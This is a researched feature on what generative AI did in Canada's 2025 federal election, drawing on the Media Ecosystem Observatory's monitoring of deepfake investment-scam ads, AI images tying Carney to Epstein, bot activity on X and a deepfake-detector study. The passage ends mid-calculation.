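# Aengus Bridgman on what generative AI did in Canada's 2025 federal election

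## The 2025 election, the fears about AI, and how Bridgman's group watched the campaign

Aengus Bridgman is a political scientist at McGill University in Montreal and directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group that has studied Canadian elections since 2019. The group monitored the campaign for the federal election of 28 April 2025, the first since generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) came into wide use. Bridgman and colleagues found a great deal of AI-generated content, much of it fraud or satire. They judged that it had little immediate effect on the vote, but described the election as a warning for later ones.

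Bridgman is an assistant professor (research) at McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy and, according to the profile page *Aengus Bridgman* of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the centre's associate director for research. On a personal website, Bridgman describes studying political behaviour and communication in Canada and other mature democracies, using surveys, census data, media data and computational methods. Earlier projects examined false beliefs about COVID-19 and Russian funding of North American political influencers. Bridgman therefore approaches AI as a scholar of voters and media, interested in who saw a piece of content and whether it changed their minds.

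McGill and the University of Toronto jointly lead the Media Ecosystem Observatory, which also coordinates the Canadian Digital Media Research Network. The network began in June 2023 with a $5.5 million federal grant, which The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, described as part of the Liberal government's plan against foreign interference and disinformation. The observatory's main account of the campaign, *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, came out in October 2025 and acknowledges partial funding from the Government of Canada. The governing party was running in the election the team studied, though the team's recommendations include some blunt demands on government.

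### The campaign and the missing news

When Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he intended to resign, the Conservatives under Pierre Poilievre led the polls by more than 20 percentage points. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, won the Liberal leadership on 9 March and became prime minister on 14 March. On 23 March he began an election campaign that the Liberals went on to win. By the start of the campaign, US President Donald Trump had changed the subject of Canadian politics. His 25% tariffs on Canadian goods had taken effect on 4 March, and he kept calling Canada the future "51st state".

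The observatory's surveys offer a plainer explanation for that large reversal than hidden manipulation. Trump and the economy were the issues respondents most often reported thinking about each day, well ahead of AI. The team concluded that US politics had affected the voting intentions of millions of Canadians.

Many of those voters were using platforms that carried no news. A Canadian Press story of 25 April 2025, published by CHCH as *‘It feels dystopian:’ AI-generated content about election flooded online news void*, traces the gap to the Online News Act of June 2023, which requires companies such as Meta and Google to compensate news outlets for sharing their content. Meta called the law "unworkable" and in August 2023 blocked news for Canadians on Facebook and Instagram. The observatory had earlier estimated that Canadians lost about 11 million news views a day across the two platforms,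 a figure the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) repeated in *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025). DFRLab, a partner of the observatory during the campaign, argued that hyper-partisan content had moved into the space left by news.

More than half of Canadians still relied on Facebook for political information after news left the platform, Bridgman told *The Guardian* on 18 April, in an interview that McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025) summarises. This created an opening for impostor news, meaning posts, advertisements and websites that copy the name, logo or design of a real outlet. Users who saw a fake CBC story on Facebook had no real CBC story there to compare it with. However, the observatory's researchers also found more Canadians going directly to the websites of legitimate news organisations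 than in previous elections.

### What people feared

Before the campaign, the observatory scanned news, surveys and social media for weak points and identified three main threats: doubt about the security and legitimacy of the count, foreign interference, and generative AI. With AI, the team was concerned about fake voting information and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voice recordings that look or sound real. Foreign states, political groups or influencers could use these tools to impersonate officials or spread false stories at scale.

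Canada's electronic intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, had issued a warning devoted entirely to AI. Its *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), which uses information up to 27 January 2025, records 102 reported cases from 2023 and 2024 in which someone used generative AI to disrupt or sway an election, across 41 elections worldwide. The previous edition, covering 2021 to 2023, recorded one. The increase is large, though some of it may reflect closer attention, since the count depends on someone noticing and reporting a case.

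The agency nevertheless thought it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine Canada's next general election. By that it meant a chance of roughly 10 to 30%, based on analysts' judgement rather than a statistical model. For an outcome this serious, that range is less reassuring than the phrase. Global News also quoted the agency's view that China, Russia and Iran would "very likely" use AI tools to try to interfere. The two forecasts are consistent because, in the agency's assessment, most AI content from foreign actors never gains much visibility. The content that does has usually been spread, knowingly or not, by popular commentators.

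In March, several AI-generated photos of Carney with Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, went viral. Ryan Broderick, who writes the internet-culture newsletter *Garbage Day*, still did not think Canadians should worry about AI in the election when he was asked on Canadaland's podcast episode *Why AI Isn’t Going To Steal Our Election* (18 March 2025). The programme's notes called the fake easy to spot. That is a fair point about crude images, but it is weaker for better fakes because people can't count the ones they fail to notice.

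Part of the disagreement is about what the harm would be. In *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, Tenove, McKay and Tworek distinguish between deception, harassment and pollution of the information system. Thousands of fakes that fool nobody can still make it harder to find or trust anything real. In their view, AI content has not yet decisively changed an election outcome, but they expect it to become a major challenge for democracy.

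Before the vote, 84% of respondents in the observatory's surveys were at least moderately concerned about AI-generated content misleading people during elections, and 81% still were afterwards. Concern about misinformation in general was a little lower and fell from 79% to 74%. The 84% combines people who were moderately, very and extremely concerned, so it measures how widespread the concern was more than how strong it was. It also does not show that anyone had seen a deepfake. Still, the figure barely changed after the election, even though the researchers themselves saw little damage.

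### How the observatory watched

The team combined several methods, since each one misses things that another can catch.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory worked with the polling firm Leger to survey about 200 people a day from 23 March to 27 April, collecting 6,955 responses. It used quotas and weights to match the population by age, gender and region. Monthly surveys of 1,400 to 1,500 people from before the campaign gave a baseline. From 12 to 14 May, the team surveyed 2,078 of the campaign respondents again and asked, among other things, which false claims they had heard. Because exposure was self-reported, these answers don't count anyone who saw a fake and thought it was real.

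To study what was being posted, researchers tracked 4,009 politicians, news outlets, influencers, government bodies and civil society groups between 23 February and 28 May, and collected 1.52 million of their posts from X, Instagram, TikTok, Bluesky, YouTube and Telegram. (In April, Bridgman gave The Canadian Press a figure of roughly 5,000 accounts.) Influencers had to post mostly about politics and have at least 10,000 followers on X or TikTok, or 5,000 on the other platforms.

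That list omits Facebook, the social media platform Canadians use most. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, the tool researchers relied on to collect public posts, in August 2024. The team wrote its own software to gather Instagram posts but had no comparable data from Facebook. The gap matters because the fraudulent advertisements were concentrated on Facebook.

Bridgman's team filled part of this gap with test accounts. It invented 39 people, which it called avatars, and gave each an age, a region, a job, interests and a political leaning. Eleven leaned right, eleven leaned left and eight were centrist. The rest were politically disengaged or represented Quebec nationalists. Together the avatars had 89 accounts on ten platforms, including Facebook. Eleven research assistants, most of them students, each ran three to five avatars from a dedicated phone. They followed pages and reacted to posts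 for about two weeks, until the platforms' algorithms showed each avatar roughly what such a person would see. After that, they checked the feeds every day.

The method was new to the group, and they had problems with it. X tended to push accounts towards right-wing content whatever their settings, Meta suspended several profiles midway, and assistants sometimes used an avatar to investigate an incident, which changed what it was shown afterwards. An avatar can establish that some content was circulating and what sort of user it reached, but not how many Canadians saw it.

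The public could also report suspicious material through an online tipline, which received more than 238 submissions. Over 60% mentioned Facebook. Some submissions were careful and factual, while others treated ordinary media bias or political disagreement as manipulation.

The observatory defines an information incident as a disruption that significantly affects the flow or integrity of information and causes, or could cause, harm. Staff graded each suspected incident, whatever its source, on a four-level scale based on its spread, the complexity of the deception, the potential harm and the effort a response would take. They reviewed the grade every 24 hours.

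| Level | Typical spread | Potential harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, potential | Too little evidence of a significant impact | Unclear or slight | Record it; usually close the case |
| 1, minor | Slow, within local or niche communities | Minor risk | Share information and context |
| 2, moderate | Noticeable on one or two platforms, with some media or influencer attention | Public concern or confusion; possibly serious risk to particular groups | Rapid investigation by a mixed team |
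| 3, major | Rapid or viral on several platforms | Could undermine the election, incite violence or badly damage public trust | Immediate large-scale mobilisation |

The team logged 35 cases during the campaign, none of which reached level 3. Two were moderate (level 2) and twelve were minor, which leaves 21 potential incidents, although a later chapter of the report counts only 14. The moderate incidents were a wave of scam advertisements dressed up as news and a surge of election-fraud claims, which came mainly from right-leaning influencers and did not depend on AI. The levels measure how far an incident spread and what it might do, not whether it changed votes, so a level 2 incident is compatible with a finding of little effect on the result.

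### From the April interview to the October report

Bridgman gave the best-known version of the assessment in a Canadian Press story that CHCH carried on 25 April, three days before election day: "We don't have any evidence yet that Canadians are being manipulated". He said manipulation could still happen but had not so far, even though the researchers had seen "tons of generative AI content". He attributed this to Canadians having become much more aware of deepfakes, manipulated content and foreign interference. That was a reasonable guess at the time, more than two weeks before the post-election survey.

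Bridgman called the situation "dystopian" and blamed Meta for allowing unmoderated fakes to take the place of news. The same story described a "tsunami" of AI content, but that was the news agency's word. A Meta spokesperson, Julia Perreira, replied that the company had around 40,000 people working on safety and security worldwide, 15,000 of them content moderators, and was working with Elections Canada. Those global figures show little about how Meta handled Canadian election content.

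By October the Media Ecosystem Observatory had moved from "no evidence yet" to a firmer claim. It judged that neither the integrity nor the outcome of the election had been compromised, and that the immediate impact of AI-powered misinformation "appeared to be low". It also said that Canada was in the "warning stage" of a development that "could be catastrophic for public opinion, truth, and trust" in future elections, citing better and more plentiful fakes and slow enforcement by platforms.

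Those October phrases belong to a team of 35 named contributors, with Bridgman listed first as director, and should not be quoted as his own. When The Canadian Press covered the report's release, his quoted remark, "This is new to this election", was about the dominance of influencers.

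## Advertisements that used AI and fake news to defraud Canadians

The Media Ecosystem Observatory rated only one AI incident of the campaign as moderate (level 2), an investment fraud. Facebook users in Canada saw paid advertisements that looked like reports from CBC, CTV or the *Toronto Star* and led to fake investment platforms, usually for cryptocurrency. The team chose level 2 because there were hundreds of these advertisements, some used deepfakes, and many set parties and leaders against each other. It judged that their main aim was to take people's money.

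The scheme began before the election. In September 2024, the national director of the New Democratic Party (NDP) told an inquiry into foreign interference about fake advertisements featuring the party's leader, Jagmeet Singh, according to the Bend Bulletin, an Oregon newspaper. DFRLab reported that researchers first spotted the election version on X. One fake interview there showed Pierre Poilievre endorsing "Quantum AI", a fraudulent platform already used against people in Australia and the United Kingdom. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, treated the Facebook advertisements as a continuation of this trend. The observatory published that report on 18 April and a second one a week later. Bridgman co-authored both.

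### How the fraud worked

The fraudsters needed a Facebook page to buy advertisements, and many created one. The second report, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025), examined the pages that were still online and found that three quarters had fewer than ten followers. Most had a name or picture connected with Canada, such as "25 Canada POD". The fraudsters also stole pages, including one that belonged to La Tienda de las Pegatinas, a Spanish maker of vinyl stickers. The company told reporters that it was still waiting for Facebook to respond (Patriquin and Temperton, 2025, *Scam political ads on Facebook take a dark turn*). Several pages advertised shoes alongside the fake news, probably to look like ordinary shops.

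By 18 April the observatory had found seven deepfake video advertisements in which Mark Carney appeared to promote the platforms, most of them styled as CBC or CTV broadcasts. *Facebook is being flooded with deepfake news reports about Mark Carney* (Patriquin, 2025) describes an elaborate example, a three-minute fake CBC report in which a deepfake of the anchor Rosemary Barton presents the story and a deepfake Elon Musk accuses Carney of lying about a passive income scheme. Other advertisements used still images of party leaders beaten up or under arrest, supposedly for revealing a secret way to make money.

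Anyone who clicked arrived at a fake news article, often on a copy of the CBC website. The article typically claimed that a party leader had kept an investment platform secret and that the public could now join. Some of the surrounding text came from real journalism. Lavigne and colleagues traced one fake article to a CBC story about Carney's financial assets. The fraudsters had copied the story's text and made a deepfake from the CBC TikTok video embedded in it. Another fake borrowed its headline, image style and quotations from a *Calgary Herald* column, so a reader who searched for one of the quotations to check it would have found it in a genuine source.

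Patriquin and Temperton concluded from their own analysis that AI had written the fake stories in full. But some passages were copied, so a mixture of copied and generated text seems more likely. The fake CBC pages also loaded their design and some of their wording from the same few web addresses, so the fraudsters could quickly set up the same article on a new site.

The article then linked to a form for contact details and invited the victim to invest a first sum, usually about $350. In one fake article, Singh supposedly said he had started with $350 and was living off the daily income.

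Some of the sites showed different content depending on the visitor's location. Lavigne and colleagues opened one link from a Canadian internet address and got a fake story about Singh. When they made their connection appear to come from the United States, Mexico, Argentina, France, Croatia or Hong Kong, the same link led to a harmless 2015 article about a musical performance. They reasoned that a fraudster seeking the largest possible audience would have shown Mexican visitors a scam in Spanish, and worried that someone was targeting Canada specifically.

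A simpler explanation is that these advertisements targeted people in Canada, so a visitor from abroad was more likely to be a moderator or an investigator than a victim, and a dull page would have deterred them. The observatory later found the same Facebook pages spreading similar scams in several countries.

### Why the advertisements became political

From about the second week of the campaign, the advertisements began to read like election coverage. They followed the news, from Trump's tariffs to the leaders' debates in mid-April, the results and, after the election, King Charles's throne speech. One headline read "Carney Destroys Poilievre's Argument in Seconds!" Some pages carried the Liberal logo, and some links could be mistaken for the party's own site.

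The articles were generally favourable to the Liberals, although they also repeated attacks on Carney as an out-of-touch elite. Lavigne and colleagues left open whether the political slant was deliberate. Either way, it made commercial sense, because Carney was usually the person shown vouching for the investment and the fraud worked better if he looked like a winner. Several advertisements called him "Canada's next PM" before anyone had voted, which irritated many commenters.

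The change worried the researchers at the time, and the Canadian Digital Media Research Network raised its threat level for the first time in the campaign. Its project director, Jennie Phillips, told Patriquin that the content could affect perceptions of parties and candidates and "ultimately impact the broader outcomes of the election". The October judgement was much less alarming.

### How many pages and how many views

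On 14 April, Patriquin counted more than 25 Facebook accounts running the advertisements. The observatory had found more than 40 pages by 18 April, 83 a week later and 100 by the end of the campaign. It found over 100 more in the following month.

These numbers include only the pages that researchers found by scrolling, searching for keywords and following up tips from the public, so the total was certainly higher. The rise doesn't show how fast the fraud grew, however. Lavigne and colleagues pointed out that Meta had become somewhat quicker at removing pages by late April. When a new page takes over the advertisements of a removed one, the count goes up even if Canadians don't see more advertisements.

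The team also considered whether the Canadian pages were part of a much larger operation. Reset Tech, a group that researches digital threats, had described networks containing an estimated 3.8 million Facebook pages worldwide, mostly dormant and with very few followers. Like pages in those networks, the Canadian pages shared profile pictures and ran identical advertisements. But none of the 83 names fitted the naming patterns of Reset Tech's main networks, and the team called the evidence inconclusive.

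The Media Ecosystem Observatory found it harder to establish how many people saw the advertisements or how many times they were viewed. The most popular one it found had more than 6,000 reactions, comments and reshares. The team couldn't see the view count but estimated more than 100,000 views. It based this on studies by academics with privileged access to Facebook's data, which give a sense of how many views usually accompany a given number of interactions.

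That is roughly 17 views for every interaction. The estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but a paid advertisement designed to provoke people may draw more comments per view than an ordinary post, so the true figure may be lower. The October report also refers to 100,000 Canadians, whereas the April calculation gave 100,000 views, and one person can see an advertisement several times.

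The actual figures available for a few advertisements were smaller. A page called Money Mindset, which used the CBC/Radio-Canada logo, ran five advertisements in French between 4 and 9 April, each for one to four hours. Together they cost about $1,000 and were shown around 10,000 times. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Social media rife with scams, foreign interference during federal election campaign* that Reset Tech found a scam that ran 11 nearly identical advertisements on 15 April and received over 32,000 impressions before Facebook removed it.

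The Money Mindset figures also show that the fraudsters needed only three victims paying $350 each to cover the whole bill.

Nobody outside Meta could add up how many views the fraudulent advertisements received. Meta's public Ad Library gives view counts only for advertisements about social issues, elections or politics, and most of the fraudsters had not declared theirs as political. Some advertisements never appeared in the library even while they were running. Non-political advertisements also disappear from it once Meta takes them down, so researchers had the least evidence about the worst cases. The observatory estimated from the minority labelled as political that the fraudsters had spent tens of thousands of dollars or more during the campaign. DFRLab called X's advertising archive "entirely unreliable as an investigative aid".

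### Who ran it

None of the pages that Lavigne and colleagues examined listed a location in Canada. Nearly 40% gave no location, and the rest most often listed the United States, followed by Ukraine and Vietnam. These locations are weak evidence of where the pages were run, because Meta does not verify them unless the advertiser declares a political advertisement. The addresses of the fake news sites are also weak evidence. Eleven of 14 domains led to servers in California, but through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites all over the world.

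Some evidence points to a Russian connection. Patriquin and Temperton found Cyrillic text in the code of some fake CBC articles. Reset Tech told them this suggested "possible Russian involvement" and linked some of the scams to a firm called TwentyOneVC, which it attributed with high confidence to Russian-speaking financial criminals in eastern Europe. This does not show that the Russian state was involved, and DFRLab said there was no confirmation that Russia had run the campaign.

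### What Meta did

Meta spokesperson Julia Perreira told Patriquin and Temperton that the company's rules already banned advertisements that defraud people or pose as a real person or brand. She called fraud around elections and other major events "an ongoing industry-wide challenge". Meta also said it had opened an investigation and was continuing to invest in new technology.

Meta removed pages, but slowly. About 40% of those the observatory had identified were gone by 16 April. On 24 April the share rose from 41% in the morning to 55% by the end of the day, because new pages tended to appear in the morning and Meta took down many of them within hours. More than a third of the identified pages were still online when the campaign ended.

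Removing a page did little to stop the video it had used. One deepfake of Carney in a fake CBC broadcast turned up on 10, 11, 13 and 16 April, each time with small changes such as a zoom or added bands around the picture. Lavigne and colleagues explained that a platform can compute a hash of a banned video, a string of characters that identifies the file, and block any upload with the same hash. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so the altered video isn't blocked. To catch the altered copies, Meta would have to compare what the videos look like.

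The researchers also tested whether software could recognise the advertisements as political without relying on advertisers to declare them. In less than an hour, they wrote a script that used LLaVA, a freely available image-recognition model small enough to run on a laptop. The script ran each of 90 screenshots through the model three times and took the majority answer. It correctly identified whether an advertisement had political content 94% of the time, and whether it showed a politician's likeness 90% of the time. The researchers called Meta's reactive approach "unconscionable".

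The test is good evidence that Meta could have sent far more of these advertisements for review. It can't show how many legitimate advertisements the same script would wrongly flag across all of Facebook, because it used 90 screenshots gathered during a scam investigation. Recognizing a politician in an advertisement is also only the first step in determining whether the advertisement is fraudulent.

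Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made images, video or audio that show, for instance, a real person saying something they never said. Fortune (2023) reported the announcement of this rule in November 2023, and Social Media Today described it as in effect before the 2024 US election, so it is older than the January 2025 date the observatory gave. In March 2025 Meta said the rule would apply ahead of the Canadian vote, according to Reuters' *Meta to seek disclosure on political ads that use AI* (2025).

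The rule covers only political and social-issue advertisements, and in 2025 it relied on advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Fraudsters had good reason not to, and the deepfake advertisements generally carried no AI label. Since 1 June 2026, Meta has also used automated detection to find AI-made material. The resulting label appears in a panel that users open from a menu on the advertisement, so they may click the advertisement without seeing the label.

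The advertisements continued after the election, and in October 2025 the observatory found them as common on Facebook as during the campaign. In January 2026 they reached Pinterest, as Amr (2026), a disinformation researcher at Simon Fraser University, recounts in *When I Saw Scam Ads on Pinterest, I Clicked*. Amr saw ten of them over two days, six featuring Carney. The links again worked only from Canada, and the scammers again used a fake CBC article to ask for $350.

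### Who believed it

From 3 April, the observatory asked respondents to its daily survey whether, in the past month, they had encountered a post or webpage that "falsely presented itself as a legitimate news source" by imitating that source's name, logo or design. In the final results, 24% said yes, 52% said no and 24% were unsure. Of those who said yes, 58% had recognised the content as fake immediately and 42% only later. In the interim results, published on 18 April and based on 2,656 respondents, 24% also said they had seen such content, of whom 60% had recognised it as fake immediately and 40% only later.

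The survey can't quite support the team's conclusion that most Canadians seemed able to recognise the fakes. Self-reports leave out anyone who still believes a fake, so the 58% applies only to people who had already realised they had seen one. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested that some of the unsure group had probably been fooled. Some of the 52% who answered "no" may have been fooled too. By their own account, about one in ten of all respondents had seen a fake and failed to recognise it at first.

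The question was also about impostor news in general. It didn't mention AI, investment fraud or Facebook advertisements, so a fake webpage made without AI would count. Lavigne and colleagues nevertheless wrote that one in four Canadians had encountered "these fake ads", and Patriquin and Temperton reported nearly the same thing. The answers don't support either statement. The survey is also poor evidence that exposure grew. According to McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on Canada’s Online News Ban* (2025), Bridgman told *The New York Times* in April that Canadians were increasingly exposed to AI-driven fake news. That may well be true over a longer period, but reported exposure to impostor news stayed level between 3 April and the interim report.

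The other evidence comes from 770 public comments on the advertisements. The researchers found that people called the content fake in about three quarters of them. In the rest, people either believed the content or their view was impossible to classify. Lavigne and colleagues warned that people who spot a fake may be more likely to comment, and that commenters may not resemble those who scrolled past. Someone who believed the offer might also have gone straight to the form without commenting.

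A fraud can succeed even if almost everyone sees through it, and the observatory did not measure how much money Canadians lost. According to Amr, Vancouver police reported in January 2026 that two people had lost $1.3 million to cryptocurrency scams over several months of 2025. One of them, an 82-year-old man, lost $800,000 after answering an online advertisement with a photo of Carney. No evidence links that advertisement to the pages the observatory tracked, but it used much the same method.

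### Votes and trust

The observatory thought the advertisements were unlikely to have significantly affected the result. It based this on signs that people recognised them and on research showing that a few advertisements rarely change how anyone votes, because people interpret what they see through their existing political views.

The study it cited, *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022), was an experiment run before the 2018 US midterm elections. People in about half of 210 Florida ZIP codes, chosen at random, saw one of two Facebook and Instagram advertisements that attacked Republicans over guns. The other ZIP codes served as a comparison. The advertisements drew more than 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. After adjustment for earlier election results, the Democratic vote share differed between the two groups by 0.04 percentage points,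 with a standard error of 0.85. That is effectively zero, although an effect of about a point in either direction remains possible. Combining this result with three earlier experiments gave an estimated average gain of 0.7 points. *Errata On Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)* corrects a separate, unadjusted estimate from 2.1 points to 0.2 and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

Much heavier advertising has also had modest effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* covers an eight-month, $8.9 million advertising campaign against Donald Trump in 2020. The campaign did not change turnout on average, but it raised turnout by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Joe Biden.

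Both experiments tested open political persuasion, not a fake news report of a party leader's arrest. A convincing lie about a candidate might work differently from an argument about guns. But the Canadian advertisements were meant to sell an investment, and their praise for Carney doesn't seem to have won over the people who responded, since most of the comments that didn't call the content fake criticized Carney or the CBC. The observatory's conclusion about votes is therefore probably right, though it rests more on this general research than on the survey.

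The researchers were more worried about trust. They argued that fake CBC reports could make people doubt real ones and damage the leaders whose faces and voices the fraudsters used. CBC's public affairs director, Kerry Kelly, told Patriquin and Temperton that the broadcaster regularly asked Meta and other companies to remove such advertisements, but "the problem persists". CBC had also contacted the Competition Bureau, which investigates false advertising. The observatory did not measure whether people who saw the fakes came to trust CBC less, so this harm is plausible but unproven. It did find one case in which the fraud added to suspicion of the election itself. A prominent influencer claimed in a widely shared video that the advertisements were foreign interference and could affect the result.

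## AI-generated political content: how much there was and how far it spread

In its October report, the Media Ecosystem Observatory said that AI use was widespread during the campaign but convincing deepfakes were rare. "Widespread" refers to the number of items, not to how many people saw them. Apart from the scam advertisements and their deepfakes of Carney, most AI-made pictures and videos of politicians were jokes or commentary. Most AI images on the platforms with usable data had small audiences, though a few items reached millions.

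### Memes, faceless accounts and machine-written text

The observatory and the Pol Comm Tech Lab, another research group, analysed nearly 700 TikTok accounts that often posted about the election but did not belong to established political organisations. About 30% either showed no identifiable person or posted mainly AI-generated content. A typical post was a meme with background music or a synthetic voice-over. These accounts were more negative than the others, repeated the same themes and were more likely to share false information.

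The 30% is the share of accounts that were faceless, not the share of political TikTok that came from AI. People can run faceless accounts without AI, and the observatory thought real individuals were behind many of them. The figure also gives an account with a dozen viewers the same weight as one with a million.

AI-written text is harder to notice than a meme. AI articles generated in Canada gave false figures for the party leaders' wealth, including $25 million for Poilievre. By March, the *Times of India* and the *Hindustan Times* had republished net-worth figures for Carney and Poilievre from such articles, which gave the figures the credibility of established newspapers. Canadian fact-checkers published corrections, but chatbots kept repeating the false claims. The observatory ranked these stories among the most visible online content about the candidates' finances but gave no view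 counts.

The Japan Times (2025) reported a boom in AI-made political books and found at least 16 books about Carney on Amazon that had come out in March, five of them on a single day. Most of the roughly 30 Carney titles published that year disappeared from the site after inquiries. These listings are good evidence that such books had become easy to produce, but they are poor evidence of influence because a book can be on Amazon without anyone reading it.

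AI-generated political content reached a larger audience on YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) identifies 42 channels that posed as Canadian news sources and drew more than five million views before YouTube suspended most of them. Much of this material came too late to affect the vote, because its most frequent subject was the recounts that followed. Twenty-three videos cast doubt on the electoral process. Seventeen raised suspicions about Vancouver South, claiming that ballots were missing or outnumbered registered voters, but no electoral district of that name existed in 2025. DFRLab thought the AI that wrote the scripts might have invented the incident. The videos favoured the Conservatives, but their makers also had a commercial motive, because channel owners believe Western audiences bring in more advertising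 money.

AI's part in one widely reported case is unclear. Bridgman told The Canadian Press in April that AI had turned a former buy-and-sell page on Facebook into a political group advocating 51st statehood. The October report covers what appears to be the same episode, involving a group called "Canadians for the 51st State and Elon Musk for Governor". It describes dormant groups revived by inauthentic accounts and does not list AI among the incident's features. Canadian users quickly called the group out as fake. The observatory found that the activity came mainly from within Canada and closed the case in early April.

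### The Carney and Epstein story

The false claim that Carney had close ties to Jeffrey Epstein spread further than any of this, and it began with real photographs. They show Carney and Ghislaine Maxwell at a festival in Oxfordshire in 2013, when Carney was governor of the Bank of England. Carney's team said that Maxwell had gone to school with his sister-in-law, and that he and Maxwell had occasionally met in public settings but were not friends, according to PressProgress' *This Photo of Mark Carney and Tom Hanks on “Epstein Island”* (2025). Full Fact had seen no evidence that Carney and Maxwell were together on Epstein's islands (*Fake image of Mark Carney on beach with Ghislaine Maxwell recirculates*, 2025). Payne's *Fact Check* (2025), for Lead Stories, found no real photograph of Carney with Epstein.

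The observatory traced the earliest mention among influential Canadian accounts to 6 January, the day Trudeau announced he would resign. Five days later, an X user replied to posts by far-right influencers with AI images of Carney, Maxwell and the actor Tom Hanks. The images carried the watermark of Grok, the chatbot built into X. An AI picture of Carney and Epstein in a pool followed on 27 January. On 13 February another user posted the image of Carney, Maxwell and Hanks on a beach, which drew 37,000 views. Other X users later added a correction, known as a community note, identifying it as AI-generated.

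The beach image began spreading rapidly on 11 March, two days after Carney won the Liberal leadership. An anonymous account that posted mainly about US politics shared it with the watermark cropped out, removing the easiest clue that it was fake. PressProgress counted about 750,000 views for that post within days and found that large accounts in France and Britain had helped spread the image. The Russian state broadcaster RT also shared a picture of Carney with Maxwell that month, apparently a real one. The observatory suggested RT's post may have encouraged the deepfakes, but AI versions had already been circulating for two months.

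By the end of the campaign, the story had more than 19 million views on X and at least 100,000 on YouTube. It also spread offline when a heckler questioned Carney about Epstein at a rally on 29 March.

To find out whether fake accounts had driven this, the observatory looked for accounts that shared the same links, replied to the same targets or posted at an implausible rate. It also counted every account that X had suspended as inauthentic. It found 41 accounts with closely matching links, 163 suspended accounts and 171 that averaged at least 175 posts a day. Three more had each posted over 90 times in one day about Carney and Epstein. They mostly replied to politicians, news outlets and influencers, hoping to steer readers towards posts that already made the claim.

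Together, these accounts produced 0.73% of the story's views on X, or roughly 140,000. In early March, before the claim was popular, a single account produced a large part of the traffic. The story began to spread quickly only when popular right-wing influencers posted about it, and the observatory concluded that they were probably its main spreaders. The search could have missed well-disguised accounts, but it would have had to miss a great many to change that conclusion.

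How much the AI images contributed is unknown. The 19 million views cover all posts about the supposed relationship, with a real photograph, an AI image or no picture, and the observatory did not publish a breakdown. The accounts with matching links mostly promoted two posts. One claimed that Carney was in Epstein's list of contacts and the other showed the real festival photographs, so part of the story spread without any AI. But the 11 March post with the cropped beach image had about five times as many views as all the suspicious accounts combined. If the observatory's total includes that post, it accounts for about 4% of the 19 million views, though the full share for AI images could be far higher.

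Even a complete breakdown would not show how much additional sharing the fakes caused, because people who shared a fake might have shared the real photograph if the fake had not existed.

View counts don't measure belief either. After the election, the observatory asked survey respondents whether they had heard of several false or contested claims, including the images linking Carney to Epstein. Most had heard of the 51st-state claim, and 23% to 31% had heard of each of the others. Some who had heard of the images may have learned of them from a fact-check. In a later survey on conspiracy theories, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that 29% to 63% of Canadians had heard of each theory, but only a small minority endorsed them.

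The images kept circulating after the campaign. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, describes a Grok-generated picture of Carney dining with Maxwell that was being shared on X in February 2026, with its watermark still visible. Carney's name appears 69 times in the Epstein files on the US Department of Justice website, but many of those results are newsletters or notices about public activities. Malashenko found no direct correspondence between Carney and Epstein.

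### Bots on X

The observatory's summary lists bots, which are accounts run by software, alongside generative AI. The bots that researchers examined in this election mostly recycled existing material.

DFRLab's *Bot-like activity targets Canadian political parties and their leaders ahead of election* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The researchers collected 3,507 posts by four parties and their leaders from 1 January to 17 April, along with 2.4 million replies, reposts and quotes. They ranked nearly 330,000 accounts by signs of automation, such as rapid replies and simple, repetitive wording, then narrowed the list to 150. Accounts attacking the Liberals outnumbered those attacking the Conservatives by about four to one. One account posted the same anti-Carney graphic at least 40 times in under two weeks.

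That graphic came from Canada Proud, a right-wing campaign group, and the accounts did not appear to make their own graphics. Some replies may have been AI-generated, but the evidence was a stray space before punctuation, which people also type. DFRLab found no clear signs of coordination and acknowledged that some of the 150 accounts were probably very active humans.

CAAD, a coalition that tracks climate disinformation, found similar activity. Its *Briefing Note* identified at least 60 suspected bots sharing the same YouTube video about Carney's former firm, Brookfield, and up to 600 accounts posting the same suspicious content. Citing the note, the observatory reported that bot-like accounts got "DO NOT ELECT MARK CARNEY" trending on X. It found that users quickly called this out and that the accounts got little engagement. It also flagged anonymous accounts with AI-generated profile pictures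 that posted anti-Liberal and pro-Trump content, again to small audiences. It warned that there was probably considerably more bot activity than anyone could see.

### An independent count

A separate team, some of whom also work at McGill, tried to measure AI images directly. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 election-related posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They ran the images through a detector trained on more than five million real and synthetic pictures. They use "deepfake" to mean any AI-generated image, including cartoons and artwork.

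The detector flagged 7.9% of the images on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky, or 5.9% overall. The Reddit figure is based on only 1,440 posts.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and the team measured both on images from the same collection that they had checked by hand. The detector caught 77.9% of the fakes and correctly passed 99.2% of the real images, so it wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. Livernoche and colleagues said that their 5.9% was therefore an underestimate but did not publish a corrected figure. The following calculation is not theirs. If *p* is the true share of AI images, the flagged share should be

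0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.059

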